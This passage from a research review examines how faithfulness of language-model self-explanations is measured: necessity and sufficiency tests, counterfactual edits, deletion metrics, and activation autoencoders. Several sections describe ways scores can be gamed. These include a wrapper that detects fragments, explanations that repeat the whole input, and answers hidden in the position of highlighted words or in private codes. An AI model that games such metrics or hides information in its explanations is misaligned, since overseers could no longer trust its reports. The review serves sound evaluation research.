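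| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

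The stated order carries some information, but three of the four average correlations are lower than swapping two neighbouring factors in a correct ranking would give. The eight models are five distinct models, with GPT-5.4 counted four times, once at each level of reasoning effort. Counting it once would lower the advisor correlation for sufficiency to about 0.30 and change the other averages by less than 0.02. The averages also leave out responses in which all three factors had the same score. Such ties are likely because, with three trials, a score can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1.

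Agreement is much higher when the cases are pooled. Across the 18 client fields, how often models cited a field correlated at 0.903 with its average necessity and 0.808 with its average sufficiency. Models can score well on this measure by often citing goals, age and investible assets, which matter for many clients. The lower correlations within single responses suggest that the cited fields are a less accurate guide to what mattered for a particular client. In the risk task, even the pooled correlations were lower, at 0.690 and 0.500. Models cited jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice influenced the rating more by both measures.

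### Stronger factors that the model left out

A model can correctly rank the three factors it cites and still omit a more important one. Pawar and colleagues therefore compared the weakest cited factor with the strongest uncited one. In the advisor task, the uncited factor scored higher on necessity in 57.6% of comparisons and on sufficiency in 58.1%. In the risk task, the figures were 25.8% and 8.9%.

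Most of these prompts gave the models little opportunity to omit anything. A model that names three of the three or four risks in a prompt leaves out at most one, but in the advisor task it always leaves out 15 of the 18 fields. The comparison also counts any difference, however small. Suppose all 18 fields mattered equally, each with a true score of 0.5 and independent trials. After three trials per field, the highest-scoring of the 15 uncited fields would score above the lowest-scoring of the three cited ones about 98% of the time, even though the model had omitted nothing more important. Real trials were probably less noisy, because Pawar and colleagues set the models' sampling randomness to zero. Some small difference would nearly always remain however many trials were run, so the tester needs to set a minimum margin.

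The size of the scores is more informative than the counts. In the advisor task, the strongest uncited field had an average PN of 0.698, compared with 0.731, 0.583 and 0.482 for the first, second and third cited fields. Its average PS, 0.492, was higher than that of any cited field. The three cited fields together averaged a PN of 0.584, and the three strongest uncited fields averaged 0.561. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because Pawar and colleagues picked the uncited fields after measuring them. Three fields drawn at random, like the random words in ERASER, would be a fairer test of how much better than chance the citations are.

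With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 less often omitted a factor that scored higher on sufficiency. In the advisor task, the share of responses with such an omission fell from 76% without reasoning to 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high effort. In the risk task, it fell from 25% to 12%, 9% and 3%. The order of the cited factors improved less steadily. In the advisor task, most of the gain came with low effort, and the correlation for necessity was lower at high effort than at medium. Reasoning may change how the model decides, so we can't tell from these figures whether its explanations got better or its decisions became easier to explain.

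### Why the two criteria disagree

In an invented case, a model recommends an estate planner to a client who is 70, has five million dollars and wants to leave it to their grandchildren. The tester measures the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) for two fields in the client's profile.

| Field | Replaced with its opposite | Kept alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| age | client is 25: model recommends an advisor for young professionals (PN = 1) | model recommends a retirement advisor (PS = 0) |
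| net worth | client has little money: model still recommends the estate planner (PN = 0) | model recommends the estate planner (PS = 1) |

Age is necessary for choosing an estate planner but not sufficient without the other fields, because many 70-year-olds want a retirement advisor. Net worth is sufficient on its own but not necessary, because the wish to leave money to grandchildren also points to an estate planner. Whether a faithful explanation puts age or net worth first therefore depends on whether it ranks the fields by necessity or by sufficiency.

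The prompt told the models to give a single ranking of factors, considering both whether changing a factor would change the outcome (necessity, or PN) and whether the factor alone would determine it (sufficiency, or PS). Among the factors that the real models cited, the correlation between the PN order and the PS order ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 in the advisor task and from 0.38 to 0.87 in the risk task. No single ranking can match both orders when they differ, so part of the low agreement comes from the question. A tester who wants to know about necessity should therefore ask only whether changing a factor would change the outcome.

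### Asking what would have changed the answer

A model can also explain an answer by describing a change to the input that would have altered it, which is called a counterfactual self-explanation. If the customer-service model states that it would have written more for a user with time to spare, the tester can rerun the conversation with such a user and check whether the answer is longer. The explanation is valid if the change does alter the answer, and minimal if no smaller change would alter it.

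Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that models can usually propose a change to the facts that would alter their prediction, or keep the change small, but not both. They had seven models make yes-or-no predictions from two to four facts, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns over $50,000. Because they ran every combination of facts, they knew the smallest change that would alter each prediction. They tested each proposed change in a fresh conversation, where the model couldn't see its earlier answer.

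When Mayne and colleagues asked for any change that would alter the income prediction, 97% of the proposals worked on average, but many were far larger than necessary. In the house-price task, OpenAI's o3 often turned a house below the $1.5 million threshold into the largest one the data allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. A change like that is almost certain to work, but it doesn't show a user the point at which the model's prediction changes. When they asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on income fell to 36%, because most proposals changed too little.

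Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways for one Llama model, and 91% of its failed proposals failed under every wording, so random variation doesn't explain the failures. Some models were poor at judging which of several changes was smallest, but o3 judged this perfectly and still failed. The written reasoning of a DeepSeek model suggests another cause, because it treated the classifier as a separate system and never addressed how the model itself would answer. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

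Newer results look better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models from the Llama and Qwen families to edit a text as little as possible so that their own classification of it would change. On film reviews, averaged over three prompt styles, the success rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. Across all their tests, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance.

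The tasks probably explain much of this difference. A model can turn a negative review into a positive one by replacing "dull" with "engaging", and almost any reader would know that this should work. The edit counts as small because it changes few letters, even if a much milder word would have been enough. Another model could have made the same edit. A model can therefore succeed at this task by editing well, with little knowledge of its own threshold between negative and positive.

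In one style of prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues first asked the model which words had caused its classification and then let it change only those. This usually produced smaller edits that overlapped more with the evidence people had marked. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it also made the edits less faithful, but in their table the success rate was higher than with the plain request in 11 of 20 settings and lower in nine. The clearest losses were for large Qwen models on film reviews, where the explanations looked better to people but were a worse guide to behaviour. The 72-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 94% to 83%.

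Training can improve a model's predictions about how changes to its input would affect its answers. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say whether and how its answer would change if part of the input were removed. The replies it was trained on described its behaviour before training, but training also changed that behaviour slightly. In held-out cases where the old and new behaviour required different replies, the trained model's reply matched its new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks, so it can't simply have memorised the training replies. The effect disappeared when Guo and colleagues left out the part of the training that kept the model's behaviour close to the original.

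### Deleting, masking and substituting

A tester can remove a factor by deleting, masking or replacing it. Deletion suits the risk task, where each passage stands alone and the rest of the prompt still makes sense without it. It is less suitable for a client profile, because a missing age, for example, may itself affect the recommendation. Masking has the same problem, especially in the sufficiency test, where 17 of the 18 fields are marked "UNKNOWN".

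Substitution keeps the input looking normal, but the new value can affect the decision too. Changing a client's age to 25, for example, gives the model a reason to choose a young professionals' advisor, so the result depends on the new age as well as on the loss of the old one. Pawar and colleagues compared substitution with masking on Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. In the advisor task, replacing a field with its opposite gave average PN scores of 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322 for the first, second and third cited factors. Masking gave 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254. The order is the same, but a tester who counts a factor as necessary when its score is above 0.4 would find two necessary factors with substitution and only one with masking.

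They also tried replacements that kept much the same meaning. When they swapped a passage in the risk task for another example of the same kind of risk, the rating still changed in about 31% of trials, whether the model had cited that risk first, second or third. Replacing the first-cited risk with a different kind changed the rating in 71%. A necessity score of 0.3 may therefore reflect sensitivity to wording, so a tester should also reword each factor without changing its meaning and compare the results. The task counts any change in the rating, even from 4 to 5, so recording the size of the change would also help.

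A replacement can sometimes remove the supposed cause and leave everything else working. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", though the code didn't use them as a maximum and minimum. Deleting the names would have broken the code, but renaming the parameters "a" and "b" left the program's behaviour unchanged and reduced the error to 1 reply in 30.

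### Single factors, sets and repeats

Testing factors one at a time misses those that can substitute for each other. In the film review, the boredom and the bad acting could each seem unnecessary because the other remained. ERASER removes the whole rationale at once, so it would detect the pair if the rationale contained both, but the score wouldn't show how much each sentence contributed. The set comparison by Pawar and colleagues has the same problem, because it averages scores from factors they changed separately. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since 18 fields form 153 pairs and 816 groups of three. A tester can start with the factors the model cited, then add uncited ones that carry similar information, such as income alongside net worth.

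The tests also differ in what they count as faithful. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two published metrics to the same self-explanations. One combines three checks, including whether the model detects that information is missing after the tester removes important words from the input. The other rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model's answer follows. The metrics disagreed on about half of the explanations. Some of this disagreement arose because Dhaini and colleagues counted only the top quarter on the combined metric as faithful, however good the rest were. Even so, a tester should choose the test that matches the claim rather than report a single figure for faithfulness.

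The request for an explanation should stay the same in every run. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking a model to explain itself may affect its decision. If the tester asks for reasons in the original run and only for an answer in the altered one, a change in the answer could come from the missing request.

The number of repeats depends on how small an effect the tester needs to detect. If a change alters the answer half the time, an estimate from three independent trials has a standard error of 29 percentage points, and one from 30 trials has a standard error of 9. Testing 18 fields for both necessity and sufficiency takes 108 calls per client with three trials per test, and 1,080 with 30. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 responses per prompt in their evaluation. They counted an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as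 leaving it alone if the rate moved by no more than 15, and they excluded the cases in between. The tester should also run the unaltered input as many times as the altered one. If the unaltered input gives a different answer in one run out of five, a necessity score of 0.2 is no evidence that the factor matters.

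## How faithfulness metrics give wrong verdicts

More repeats make a necessity or sufficiency score less noisy, but they can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. For example, a tester might delete a sentence from a film review to measure how much a classifier relied on it. The classifier's confidence may fall partly because the review looks odd with a sentence missing, and more repeats would only give a more precise estimate of the two effects combined.

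### Inputs unlike the training data

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on how a classifier responds to fragments of a review. The classifier learned from whole reviews, so nobody can say in advance how it will respond to a tenth of the words without the rest. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to distinguish whole texts, highlighted words alone, and texts without the highlighted words. For the fragments, it also had to predict the label that the highlights supported. It was right on 85% to 94% of film-review inputs, depending on how the highlights had been chosen, and on up to 99.8% of inputs from a set of yes-or-no questions. Since a small network can recognise fragments this reliably, the model under test may well treat them differently from whole texts too.

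Herrewijnen and colleagues cite other ways that chatbots react to damaged text. Sometimes a model refuses the altered input, and sometimes it still predicts a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been removed.

A tester can check for this problem by removing the same number of words at random. If the model's confidence falls about as much as it did when the highlighted words were removed, damage to the text may explain the whole fall. This control is imperfect because highlighted words are often adjectives and nouns, and removing those may damage the text more than removing random words does.

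One repair, ROAR (remove and retrain), also deletes the highlighted words from the training texts and trains a new model on what is left, so that texts with gaps resemble its training data. But as Hsia and colleagues point out, the new model is not the one the tester wanted to explain. Training the original model on randomly masked texts from the start avoids this problem, but only a tester who builds the model can do that.

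Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, damaged the input more gently by randomly setting to zero some of the numbers that represent each word in the network. For comprehensiveness, they zeroed more numbers in words the explanation rated as more important. For sufficiency, they zeroed more in words it rated as less important. They measured diagnosticity, the share of comparisons in which a metric gives a better score to a real method of rating words than to random ratings. Diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency.

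Guessing would score 0.5, so the repaired metrics did about as well as chance. The original scores, well below 0.5, may look worse than they are because both metrics cut off negative values at zero, which can produce ties, and a tie counts as a failure. The repair also needs access to the network and an importance rating for every word, so it can't be applied to a reason that a commercial chatbot gives in a sentence. A better way to test that kind of reason is to make a replacement that keeps the input natural, such as renaming the parameters in the random-number function.

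### What the model predicts from nothing

Some answers need no evidence from the text. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives an example from a set of comments by Wikipedia editors, in which annotators had highlighted any personal attacks. The comment "makes sense. have a good one." contains no attack, so nothing is highlighted. The classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty input, so the empty rationale gets a sufficiency of 0.971 (on the paper's reversed scale, where 1 is the best score). Its comprehensiveness is 0, because removing nothing leaves the prediction unchanged.

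They correct for this with the null difference, which is the confidence the model loses when it gets no input at all. In the notation used for ERASER, with m(∅) for the model's confidence in the same answer on an empty input, their formulas amount to

null difference = max(0, m(x) − m(∅))

normalised sufficiency = 1 − max(0, m(x) − m(r)) / null difference

normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, m(x) − m(x∖r)) / null difference

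with both scores confined to the range from 0 to 1. For the harmless comment, the null difference is 0.029. The empty rationale loses exactly that much, so its normalised sufficiency is 0.

The invented film review from the previous section shows how much the correction can matter. The classifier was 90% confident on the full review, 85% on only the sentence about boredom, and 88% on the review without that sentence.

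| Confidence on an empty input | Null difference | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.88 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

Because the rationale and the three original measurements are the same in every row, a tester can't tell which row applies without running the empty input.

On a fact-checking dataset, human rationales seemed more comprehensive for refuted claims than for supported ones. Normalisation closed the gap, so Carton and colleagues attribute it to the model's default answer. A similar gap between negative and positive film reviews remained after normalisation.

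The main limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that the formulas divide by a number close to zero when the model would give nearly the same answer to an empty input. A change of one percentage point in confidence can then move a score from one end of the scale to the other. It would be better to report such cases separately. An empty input is also very unusual, so the baseline itself has the problem described above.

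For a chatbot, the tester has to decide what counts as an empty input. In Pawar and colleagues' advisor task, it could be a client profile with all 18 fields marked "UNKNOWN". If a model recommends a general financial planner for that profile, any single field will tend to look sufficient for the same recommendation to another client, whatever the field contains.

### Answers hidden in the choice of words

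The position of highlighted words can also reveal the answer. In the classifiers described earlier, a selector picks words out of a text and a predictor receives only those words. The selector could classify a review itself, then highlight words near the start if the review is positive and near the end if it is negative. The predictor could then get the answer from the positions without using the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. It counts as faithful by the usual standard because the predictor depended only on the highlighted text, but the highlighted words don't show a reader why the review was classified as positive or negative.

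Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the positions carry information by training a separate network to predict a classifier's decision from the positions alone. On news stories sorted into four topics, where chance is 25%, the network was right 35% to 42% of the time for three kinds of classifier. On one set of film reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 54% of the time for one kind and 69% for another.

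As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the positions, because reviewers may put praise and complaints in different places. They also tried to guess the decision from the length of the highlighted text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters, and got 43% to 48% on the news stories. But the same counts from the full text already gave 41%, so the highlighting added little.

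Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a much clearer case. They trained a selector and a predictor together to recognise handwritten digits, and let the selector pass only one of an image's 784 pixels to the predictor. The predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel can't show the shape of a digit, but the selector can use a different position for each of the ten digits, and the predictor can learn which digit each position stands for.

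Jethani and colleagues' detector, EVAL-X, is a separate model that learns to recognise digits from random sets of pixels, where each pixel has an even chance of being included. Because the positions are random, they carry no code for EVAL-X to learn. Given the single pixels, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing. For a selector that Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid such codes, accuracy fell only from 93.8% with its own predictor to 86.7% with EVAL-X. ROAR would have missed the problem, because a model retrained on the selected pixels can learn the code as the first predictor did.

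A code can also hide a factor that matters. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on hot drinks on cold days and iced drinks on warm days, so temperature always matters. Many methods replace each unselected value with zero, so the selector can leave out the temperature on every warm day and the predictor can treat the zero as a sign of warm weather. On artificial data with a factor of this kind, Jethani and colleagues found that three methods that train the selector and predictor together selected the factor only 24% to 62% of the time.

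Ellinson and colleagues replace unselected values with random draws from the data, so a missing value looks like any other. Drawing each value separately can still produce unlikely combinations, such as a freezing day with high sales of iced tea, which a predictor could in principle learn to recognise. They found no sign of this in their experiments, even when the factors were highly correlated.

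EVAL-X can also give a good score to an explanation made without looking at how the classifier works. Hsia and colleagues took a classifier's predicted label and highlighted the ten words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X still recovered the right label 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. They counted only a drop of more than 10% as detection, so this one went undetected. With 100 words, the difference vanished. EVAL-X tests whether the highlighted words support the label. These words do, since a review that contains "dreadful" is probably negative, but that doesn't show that the classifier used them.

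Written explanations can give an answer away more directly by stating it, so Pal and colleagues deleted stated answers before passing reasoning from one model to another. Text descriptions of activations can also contain a private code.

### Higher scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues used their fragment detector to build a wrapper that raises a classifier's scores. When the detector recognises a whole text, the wrapper passes on the original classifier's output. When it recognises highlighted words alone, the wrapper reports 100% confidence in the label they support. When it recognises a text without its highlighted words, the wrapper reports 0%. The table shows comprehensiveness scores for four kinds of highlight on film reviews.

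| Highlights | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The wrapper changed neither the classifier's accuracy on whole reviews nor its highlights. Yet random highlights with the wrapper scored well above the best real highlights without it. On two other datasets, the detector sometimes mistook a whole text for a fragment, which lowered accuracy by up to 1.5 points.

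Nobody is likely to build such a wrapper by accident, but the risk matters when a company reports scores for its own model or when training rewards the score. High scores for random highlights would be a warning sign, but Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each kind of highlight, so this check could miss a wrapper trained only on the highlights that the company reports. Replacing words with natural alternatives is harder to game because it leaves no gaps to detect.

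A model can game the counterfactual insertion test without a wrapper by repeating its whole input in every explanation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) calls a metric α-gameable if some model can score α on it when its mentions of a word are statistically independent of whether the word changed its answer. The paper proves that the insertion test is 1-gameable on every dataset, since a model that repeats its input this way gets a perfect score.

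The correlation between mentions and changed answers doesn't have this flaw, since no such model can score above 0. But it has another weakness. Let TPR be the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations mention, FPR the share of harmless insertions that they mention, and k the number of answer-changing insertions for each harmless one. The correlation is

φ = √k (TPR − FPR) / √[(k·TPR + FPR)(k(1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)]

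Suppose a model mentions 80% of the insertions that changed its answer and 20% of the others. If half of all insertions change the answer, φ is 0.60. On the ComVE dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of the largest Qwen model in the study, and at that rate φ would be 0.17. When so few insertions change the answer, mentioning the others lowers φ a lot, so asking for concise explanations raises it. Siegel and colleagues saw this with Qwen, and a tester could easily mistake the higher score for an improvement in faithfulness.

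Their alternative, F-AUROC, doesn't depend on k. They request explanations under five different instructions about length, plot TPR against FPR for each, and measure the area under the outer boundary of the points. The score ranges from 0.5, for uninformative explanations, to 1. With only the one pair of rates above, it would be 0.80 no matter how rare the answer-changing insertions were. F-AUROC still covers only the inserted words, which are all adjectives and adverbs. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained on such scores could learn to mention every adjective and adverb and nothing else.

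### Explanations known to be true or false

In the examples so far, nobody knew which explanations were faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create cases where this is known. They make two versions of a language model, one edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. "Rihanna is a researcher" faithfully explains the first model's answer but not the second's. In the main experiments, the edit is a statement added to the prompt, and the explanations are ready-made sentences that fit each edit.

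A metric's causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation strictly above the unfaithful one. The table shows results for the models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on fact-checking questions like this one and on questions that ask how many objects in a list belong to a category. Four of the tests alter the explanation, which they treat as reasoning written before the answer.

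| Test | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cut the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| replace it with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| add mistakes to it | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| paraphrase it | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| counterfactual insertion | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

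The first three tests score reasoning as more faithful the more the answer changes, and the paraphrasing test does the opposite. Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, scoring above 0.5 on all four tasks for both models, though significantly so in only five of the eight cases. No test did significantly better than chance on questions that take several steps of reasoning.

The scores near zero mostly reflect ties. Simulatability and counterfactual insertion give each explanation a pass or a fail, and if both explanations in a pair get the same grade, the comparison counts as a failure. On fact-checking with Qwen, for example, the test that replaces reasoning with dots scored 0.824 when it measured the change in the model's confidence, but 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. Counterfactual insertion had another problem, because a ready-made sentence about Rihanna's profession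 was unlikely to mention a randomly inserted adjective. Its score of zero shows only that it couldn't separate these pairs, not that it favours unfaithful explanations.

A metric that works on one model can rank explanations the wrong way round on another. Replacing the reasoning with dots picked out the faithful explanation about four times in five on Qwen but fewer than three times in ten on Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that strange inputs are partly responsible, such as the broken sentence left when an explanation is cut short. Whatever the reason, a tester has to validate a metric on the model being tested.

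The benchmark depends on the edits working. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by comparing the probabilities each edited model assigned to the two explanations, since a successful edit should make the faithful one more probable. The faithful explanation was nearly always more probable on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on a fourth task, about capital cities, probably because the edits contradicted facts the models had learned thoroughly. The scores on that fourth task therefore mean little. One metric, which compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation, scored 0.939 on it with Gemma and 0.318 with Qwen.

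### Metrics that disagree

Two metrics can also lead to opposite conclusions when both work as intended. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations in opposite orders. The paper shows that every pair among sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity is rank-non-equivalent. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the actual change, so lower is better.

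Suppose removing "boring" from a review lowers a classifier's confidence by 0.30 and removing "long" lowers it by 0.20. Two explanations assign these words different importance, but comprehensiveness tests only the word that each ranks first.

| | "boring" | "long" | Infidelity | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| explanation A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.185 | 0.30 |
| explanation B | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.004 | 0.20 |

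Explanation A scores better on comprehensiveness and Explanation B on infidelity, and neither result is a measurement error. A ranks the words correctly, which is enough for the better comprehensiveness score even though it exaggerates the difference between them. B gets the ranking wrong but scores better on infidelity because its sizes are nearly right.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" leaves open which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result in each comparison, and how to combine the results. In their view, what the explanation is used for has to justify these choices. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to list the principal reasons. One bank has proposed picking the reasons by their average contribution to the score, using a method based on game theory. Shanklin and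 colleagues find that the rules on these notices justify some of the choices in that procedure but not others.

On this view, an applicant who plans to reapply benefits most from reasons that pass a necessity test, because those are the ones worth changing. An auditor may want to know whether an applicant's postcode was enough to cause a refusal, which is a question of sufficiency. The argument covers highlighted inputs and importance scores, so it offers a way to think about free-text explanations but not a procedure for testing them. It also doesn't stop a lender from trying several metrics and then justifying the most flattering one. To prevent that, the lender would have to name the metric before seeing any scores.

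### Training on the score

A faithfulness metric is more likely to give a wrong verdict when developers train a model to do well on it. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained two chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to name the word that mattered most to their classification of a text. To find the right word for each training text, they replaced the words one at a time with "[REDACTED]" and chose the one whose replacement reduced the model's confidence most. They scored explanations in much the same way, by redacting the word that the model named and checking whether its classification changed.

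On short messages labelled positive or negative, the larger model's score rose from 0.140 to 0.255. Models were also trained to redact the text themselves or to edit it so that the classification would change. Across both models, three datasets and three styles of explanation, scores rose in 15 of 18 settings. Training on correct classifications instead had little effect or lowered the scores, so the gains came from training on explanations.

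The trained model's score of 0.255 was close to the 0.304 its training explanations received. Both scores are low because removing even the best single word doesn't change the classification of most messages, and the test counts any one-word explanation of those messages as unfaithful.

Doi and colleagues looked at explanations that passed the test to see whether the models had merely learned tricks that suit it. A model trained on the short messages named words like "hate" and "love" when explaining how it classified them, but "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" when explaining how it sorted news stories by topic, so it had evidently not learned a fixed list of words. It may still have learned to pick words that are typical of a topic, which any good reader could do without knowing anything about the model. Training could also have made the model more sensitive to the "[REDACTED]" marker, which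 would raise the score even if the explanations stayed the same. One could check this by using the trained model to score the explanations given before training.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* used a target that is harder to game, since it rewards mentions of influential words and penalises mentions of harmless ones. It tested hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", as well as the inserted words covered earlier. Training on hints raised the correlation between mention and influence from near zero to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. This improvement hardly transferred between the two kinds of insertion. Llama reached 0.178 on hints after training on random words, but there was no such effect in the reverse direction or for Qwen. This suggests that the models mostly learned to handle a particular kind of insertion rather than to report influences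 in general.

The study also checked for side effects and found that the explanations did not copy more of the prompt but became shorter, especially when they left out the insertion. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention a harmless word, but it may also omit context that a human reviewer needs.

Two features of the set-up limit what the result shows. The researchers recorded which insertions changed the model's answers before training and never updated the record, although training can also change the answers. Part of the gain could therefore come from the model's decisions changing to fit the old record more closely. The researchers also balanced the data so that half of the insertions had changed the answer. On such data, a model that mentions 77% of influential insertions and 23% of the rest has a correlation of 0.54, close to Llama's result for inserted words. If just 1.4% of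 insertions were influential, as in the ComVE example, only one in 22 of the insertions the same model mentioned would be influential.

### Using the metrics with controls

Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. These tests change the input and compare the model's answers before and after. They assume that any difference comes from the change, that inputs which look alike to people are alike for the model, and that each part of the input contributes independently. Language models violate all three assumptions. They can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, a missing comma can alter the answer, and they can fall back on what they learned in training when the input lacks the information they need. Altered inputs written by another model may also contain patterns that the tested model can exploit.

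They propose judging self-explanations by whether the explanations help people make decisions. But they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still requires a way to detect one. They also encourage further work on faithfulness, and most of their objections are reasons to add controls to faithfulness tests rather than abandon them.

The repeats and rewordings recommended for single decisions deal with random variation and sensitivity to wording. A client profile with every field marked "UNKNOWN" shows what the model recommends from general knowledge. A few pairs of explanations, each with one known to be true and one known to be false, would show whether the chosen metric can distinguish the two on this model. Such pairs can be made by adding a false fact to the prompt, as Zaman and Srivastava did.

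A negative result also needs controls. A prediction can stay the same when the words named by a faithful explanation are removed, because another reason in the input may have been enough by itself, as the complaint about the acting was in the film review. Herrewijnen and colleagues are therefore too quick to suggest that an unchanged prediction makes the explanation unfaithful.

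## Rebuilding an internal state from its description

To check whether the customer-service model represents its users as hurried when they aren't, a tester has to work with the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer, because editing the model's input can't settle the question.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applies a reproduction test to activations. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a single activation, which is a list of numbers, and describes it in English. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The reconstructor is the receiver in this test, but it has to reproduce a state instead of a behaviour.

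### The round trip

The activation enters the verbalizer where the embedding of a word would normally go, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one the activation came from. Training reduces the error of the round trip:

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

Here h is the original activation scaled to length 1, z is the description, R(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E is an average over activations from a large body of text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

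Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

where h̄ is the average activation. This is much like the gap closed, with the average activation as the baseline and the original one as the target. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

Nothing in the loss requires the description to be readable. The two copies could in principle exchange meaningless strings, and in some early runs the text did become garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two measures to prevent this:

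- A warm start. Before the main training, both copies learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
- A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the verbalizer's current choice of words and its choice just after the warm start. A description that drifts far from the style of the summaries costs the verbalizer reward.

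The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The warm start also affects the content of the descriptions. Claude was instructed to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of the text, but could see only the text, so the verbalizer learns to write about a model's thoughts from another model's guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

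### Evidence from the developers

The descriptions are most convincing when a different method confirms them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began to reply in it, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with responses still in the original language.

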